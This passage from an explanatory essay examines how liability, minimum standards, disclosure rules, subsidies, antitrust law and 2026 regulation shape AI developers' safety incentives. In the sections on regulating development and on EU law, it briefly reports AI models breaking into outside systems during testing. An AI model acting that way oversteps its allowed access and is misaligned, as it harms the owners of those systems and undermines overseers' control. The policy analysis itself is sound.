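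Apptopia reported that Claude lost 7.0% of its daily users in the US in August, the month after Anthropic's first disclosure. But the decline began before the disclosure, which Anthropic made only at the end of July. If Claude was 12.4% below its June peak in August, it must have lost nearly 6% in July. The market was shrinking too. Excluding Copilot, it fell 3.4% in August, its third monthly decline in a row. Apptopia's comparable figures end in August, so they don't cover the later disclosures.

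Market shares might not have moved even if people were alarmed. When several leading developers report similar failures, a worried user has no obviously safer chatbot to switch to. Some might use AI less, which would shrink the market without changing anyone's share. Apptopia looked in its September brief for signs of a backlash against AI, mainly over data centres, and found the market still growing from year to year, though more slowly each month.

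Daily figures for each app around each disclosure would be much more useful, especially from days when only one developer had bad news. Figures on business cancellations would help too, although a company mid-contract may take months to leave. If customers did punish these disclosures, developers would have a reason to prevent such failures, but also to keep quiet about them.

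## Rules and agreements that change the incentives

Customers seldom punish a developer for harm to other people, so further pressure has to come from the law or from agreements between developers. Either works much better if it binds every competitor. In the example with two developers, a brief test earned each firm 5 more than a thorough one. Suppose a regulator charges firm A 6 for a brief test but has no power over firm B. A switches to thorough testing, while B still tests briefly. Harm to outsiders falls from 12 to 6, but A's profit falls from 6 to 1 and B's rises from 6 to 12. If B spends the extra profit on expansion, it may end up serving most of the market.

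### Liability

Liability discourages corner-cutting by making developers pay for harm to others. It might seem that they should pay for all of it. Choi and colleagues show that the best amount is lower if users also get benefits that the developer cannot charge for. A developer that paid for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit would hold back products worth releasing. The developer's choice matches society's if

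*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*),

where *L* is the developer's liability for a disaster, *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to users of a safe product. All three are multiples of the developer's profit from a safe product in one period.

Suppose a safe product earns its developer $100 million and is worth another $400 million to users, while an unsafe one does $10 billion of harm. Then *D* is 100, *C* is 4 and *L* is 20, which means a liability of $2 billion. If the product has a 3% chance of being unsafe, one period on the market is worth 0.97 × 500 − 0.03 × 10,000 = $185 million to society. A developer liable for the full $10 billion would expect to lose $203 million and would not release the product. With a liability of $2 billion, it would expect to gain $37 million.

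At a 10% risk, society's expected loss would be $550 million and the developer's would be $110 million, so the developer would rightly hold the product back. But if the developer owned only $500 million, a court could take no more than that, and the developer would expect to gain $40 million by releasing the product.

Even the right liability does not always stop two competing firms from releasing too early. In the release-timing example, the first mover kept 80% of the market, tests caught 90% of unsafe products, and the products were either both safe or both unsafe. With a liability of $2 billion, waiting would be best for both society and the firms' joint profits at any risk above 5.8%. Competing firms would still release early at risks up to 6.7%, and might do so up to 7.4% if each expected the other to. A liability of about $2.6 billion would prevent early release above 5.8%, but it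 would make a developer without a close rival too cautious. The regulator would also need to know how large the first-mover advantage was and how good the tests were.

Choi and colleagues therefore suggest weakening the causes of the race as well. Public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, would give customers alternatives and make a head start less valuable. Giving universities more computing power and data could make the technology more varied, so one flaw would be less likely to affect every product. Where such measures are too weak, they see a case for direct regulation. A drawback of open-weight models is that their developers cannot recall them if they prove unsafe.

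*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can help prevent even a catastrophe that would leave no court to award damages. A developer about to release a powerful system cannot tell whether a failure would be merely expensive or fatal to everyone, because the same fault could cause either. Fear of having to pay damages may therefore stop a release that could have been catastrophic. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that two firms can keep to a slower pace more easily if they bear some of society's losses. In both cases, liability works only if courts can trace harm to a developer and collect from it, which is difficult if the developer is abroad and has no local assets.

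### Minimum standards that backfire

A minimum standard forbids the least safe choices instead of charging for them. It can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company, according to *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026). The paper models a provider of a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one field, such as a company making software for doctors. The regulator first announces the minimum, then the provider invests in performance and safety, and then the specialist adds more of each. The two companies share the revenue, and neither earns anything if one of them walks away.

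The numbers below come from Laufer and colleagues' main example, multiplied by 100. Each point of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds *x* points pays *x*²/100, so each point costs more than the last. Without a rule, each company adds 25 points, because a further point would cost more than the 0.5 it would bring the company. Each company's profit from safety is 25 − 6.25 = 18.75.

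Now suppose a rule requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 points. This lowers safety even though the companies already exceed the minimum. If the provider adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 40 points itself before it can sell the product. The provider then gets 20 without investing anything, which is better than 18.75, so it stops investing and the total falls from 50 to 40.

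| Minimum required | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Provider's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| **40 from the finished product** | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| **60 from the finished product** | 0 | 60 | 60 | 30 | −6 |
| **40 from the provider** | 40 | 25 | 65 | 16.5 | 26.25 |
| **50 from the provider, 100 from the finished product** | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

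In the third row, the specialist loses money on safety but stays in business because it also earns 18.75 from performance. The rule backfires in this example if the minimum is between 37.5 and 50. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires whenever three conditions hold: costs have this general form, both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation, and work on one does not make the other much more expensive. In the researchers' simulations, weak rules still backfired when the companies could renegotiate how they split the revenue.

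The last row is better for everyone. Each company normally underinvests because it pays the full cost of its safety work and gets half the revenue. A rule that binds both companies can achieve the better result, but a promise could not. If the provider added 50 points, the specialist would do best to add only 25, leaving the provider with 12.5. The provider would foresee this and add 25 as before.

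In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares a rule that applies only to specialists to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then check less. He also notes that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### Why Tsoy's model does not backfire

Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never reduces investment in safety. In the model's example, each downstream firm wants safety data equivalent to 100 of its own examples, and the provider's 2,500 general examples supply half of that. Requiring a total of 80 changes nothing, because each firm already has the equivalent of 100. Requiring 150 makes each firm collect 100 examples of its own instead of 50, while the provider still collects 2,500.

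The two models differ in how firms behave without a rule. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 25 points however much the provider has done, so the provider's work makes the product safer and raises revenue. A minimum standard can stop the provider's work from having these effects, because the specialist must then make up for whatever the provider leaves out. In Tsoy's model, firms already make up the difference, since each has a target and buys only what the provider has not supplied, so a weak standard gives the provider no new opportunity to free-ride.

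How the provider is paid also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after collecting data, so it recovers part of what it saves the firms. Laufer and colleagues' provider gets a share of revenue that does not depend on who paid for safety. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modeling competition and bargaining. If Tsoy is right, backfiring is more likely when a provider sells access at a standard price than when it negotiates with each customer.

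Strict standards can also stop firms from using AI in Tsoy's model. Suppose AI saves each firm 300 before fees and the cost of data and accidents. With a data total of 100, those costs come to 150 per firm, so using AI is worthwhile. If the standard required 400, accidents would cost only 25, but the firm's own data would cost 350. The combined 375 exceeds the savings, so the firm would stop using AI. Strict rules on the provider can likewise drive it out of the market. That may be the right outcome for a dangerous product, but when the product is mostly harmless, customers lose more than they gain in protection.

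A standard for the provider can also save money without improving safety. The provider's first 10,000 examples would only replace data the firms would have collected themselves. Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents, so it does not establish how strict a rule against catastrophic misuse should be.

### Audits and disclosure

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which real regulators do not have. In the first example, a charge of 6 worked only if regulators caught more than five in six careless firms. Audits raise the chance of catching a careless firm, but they add little if the developer chooses the auditor or decides what the auditor may see.

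MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that rules about public release would not have covered the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while companies were developing and testing models. They cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. They propose that policymakers oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. Such rules would address harm from testing, which the models of release decisions leave out.

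Disclosure rules change what customers, investors and rivals know. They reduce free-riding on finding faults if every developer has to report what it finds, but they reduce corner-cutting only if someone acts on the information. They can also give developers a reason to hide problems. Suppose admitting an incident costs a developer $10 million in sales, and one concealed incident in five becomes public anyway. The developer expects to lose $2 million in sales by concealing the incident, so it will report it only if the penalty for being caught exceeds $40 million.

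Developers may also disagree with regulators about what they must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the EU's duty to report incidents has important limits, and that regulators need to interpret it in light of its purpose to learn of events like the Hugging Face break-in. It finds that American state laws may also be poorly equipped for such events.

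### Paying for safety work

A subsidy makes safety work cheaper, so firms are less tempted to leave it to others. In the example from Tsoy's model, a subsidy covering three-quarters of the firms' data costs would raise the total from 100 to 200. A fine that made accidents four times as expensive would have the same effect. The subsidy costs public money, while the fine reduces profits and may slow the use of AI.

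The subsidy has to go to the right company to improve safety. Halving the provider's data costs would raise its collection from 2,500 examples to 10,000, but the firms would then collect none, and total safety would still be 100. Subsidizing the provider improves safety when the firms have already stopped collecting their own data.

Subsidizing safety work or making it more productive does not end a race. In Gan's scenario, labs responded to more productive safety research by going faster, which cancelled part of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh find that constant racing could remain an equilibrium even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI could develop. Any developer can also decline a subsidy and carry on as before.

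In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) looks for ways to encourage safety while mandates are scarce. He notes that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point belt and in effect let other carmakers use the design. Governments could reward AI developers for similar generosity, for example by paying them for safety methods that rivals adopt. Paying after adoption would also avoid funding research that nobody wants.

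### Fewer developers, or a public one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare, because when fewer competitors share the same resources, they spend less of them on speed. Restricting firms' computing power is less reliable, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the market is above the model's critical size but raises the risk when the market is below it. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that a government might therefore limit the number of competitors and support the ones that remain.

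This conflicts with the suggestion that governments should help open-weight competitors. Choi and colleagues want to make a lead in the product market less valuable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead study a race for a single prize, in which each extra firm makes the others hurry. A government would have to decide which race worried it more. It would also have to accept higher prices, since fewer sellers can charge more, and its limit would not apply to developers abroad. Also, in Polborn's earlier model, two players were more dangerous than five.

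A cautious public project is another option in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The earlier example of firms dividing a budget suggests that its effect depends on whether it replaces a private developer or joins the race. If a public project that spent 15% of its budget on speed replaced one of the two firms, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 17%, the same drop as when one firm committed to that pace. If it instead joined the race as a third competitor, both firms would raise their spending on speed from 25% to 26%, and the risk would fall only to 24%. If it joined and spent 20% on speed, the risk would be slightly higher than in the original race. A government would therefore have to protect its project from pressure to win.

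### Agreements between developers

Developers can also agree to a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies this as an agreement between competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows why it could work. In the case where two teams chose a safety level of 0.75, they would choose complete safety if the winner had to give the loser a fifth of the prize, because losing would no longer be bad enough to justify risking a disaster.

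Who receives that fifth makes a large difference. If the winner gave it to the public instead of the loser, the formula would still give 0.75, because the winner would have less to gain from the race but also less to lose in a disaster. With five teams, an agreement would need to split the prize almost equally, with about 26% for the winner and 18% for each of the others. A company confident of winning would probably refuse those terms.

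Another problem with an agreement to slow down is that each party gains by breaking it. Inspections can help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when one developer might break away and win. If only some developers agree to slow down, the rest can also catch up.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

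Competition law can make safety agreements between AI developers illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Companies can share a list of jailbreaks at fairly low legal risk, because sharing it does not settle what any of them will sell or when. An agreement to delay new models for six months looks much more like a cartel, because customers would have to wait for better products and no company would have to worry about a rival releasing one sooner.

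American courts are unlikely to accept safety as a general excuse for restraining competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who wanted to pause development together would have to make a very similar argument.

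European law gives competitors more room to cooperate. It exempts agreements that improve products or technology, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. AI developers might defend a shared minimum standard for safeguards in the same way, but they would find it harder to defend a halt to all new models.

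A legislature could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law outright or extend the partial protections that already exist. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times their losses, but the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages against registered research ventures and standards bodies to actual losses. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises.

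A broad antitrust exemption for anything called safety would let companies coordinate their launch dates and then raise prices. A narrower one could let them cooperate on tests, safeguards and incident reports but not on prices or customers. Allowing a joint pause would require more trust, and officials would probably set its length. A law that imposed the same pause on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.

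### The law in December 2026

The EU has the strongest general powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A developer with €40 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. If skipping a test earned it €300 million, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of having to pay was above 25%. If skipping the test earned €1.5 billion, even the maximum fine would be too small, and the Commission would have to rely on its power to restrict market access.

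The AI Act also places separate duties on companies that build applications, so the work does not all fall on one layer of the supply chain. The Act may be weakest on testing. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their models had broken into outside systems during tests. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

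The United States has no general licensing law for AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But in the same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic restrict foreigners' access to its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Fast Company Middle East. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

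The restriction cost one developer sales but left its rivals free to sell, and it did nothing to slow foreign competitors. Fast Company Middle East notes that China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 within weeks and later let anyone download it. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". Developers that expect the government to single companies out have a reason to please officials, but not necessarily to make their models safe.

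State legislatures have been busier than Congress. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. Few concern the safety of the most advanced models. California's law on those models requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in more than $1 million an hour, so the law probably has more effect through publicity than through fines. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect people.

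Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

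| Measure | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Providers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Models kept off the EU market, and possibly research and testing |
| **US pre-release access** | Nobody formally, though the government has used export controls against one company | Developers that decline, and foreign rivals |
| **California's law** | Large developers of advanced models | Smaller developers, and any duty to reach a set level of safety |
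| **Paris Call** | Nobody legally, since its promises are voluntary | Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments |

None of these measures binds every competitor. The AI Act comes closest, because Chinese and American companies must follow it to sell models in Europe, but it cannot stop them from racing to build more powerful models at home. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which favours slowing down, acknowledges the usual objection that Chinese companies would keep going if everyone in Silicon Valley paused.

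Governments can weaken their own rules to compete with foreign rivals, much as developers weaken safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that removing safeguards produces shared danger instead of security. Choi and colleagues note that the US government has promised to remove burdensome regulation and that the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the AI Act until 2027. They conclude that avoiding a global race to the bottom may require cooperation between the United States and China. Even without such cooperation, a rule can still be worth having if most of the harm it prevents comes from products sold at home.

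### Whether rules protect incumbents

Rules can also keep new competitors out. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. The leading developers might therefore favour a costly rule even if it did little for safety. Reason voiced this suspicion in the title of *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

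This dispute has become public over open-weight models. In July 2026, while the US government was considering limits on them, Nvidia organized a letter in their defence. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026) wrote on Techdirt that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, claimed to oppose a ban but wanted to forbid everything that made such models good. Anthropic would gain from weaker competition, and Nvidia would gain from more companies running AI models on its chips, so commercial interest does not determine who is right.

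The race models also predict that large developers would support a useful rule that binds every competitor. The burden a rule would place on its supporters is more revealing than their support. A duty to delay dangerous AI models would fall mainly on the leading developers, whereas a requirement to produce many documents would be easiest for companies that already have large legal departments.

Exempting small developers from safety rules makes it easier for them to enter the market but leaves them free to cut corners. Newcomers may already have less reputation to lose, according to Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. Regulators could base the exemption on a model's capabilities instead of the company's revenue, so that a small company with a dangerous model would have to follow the same rules as a large one. Someone would first have to pay for tests to identify the dangerous models.
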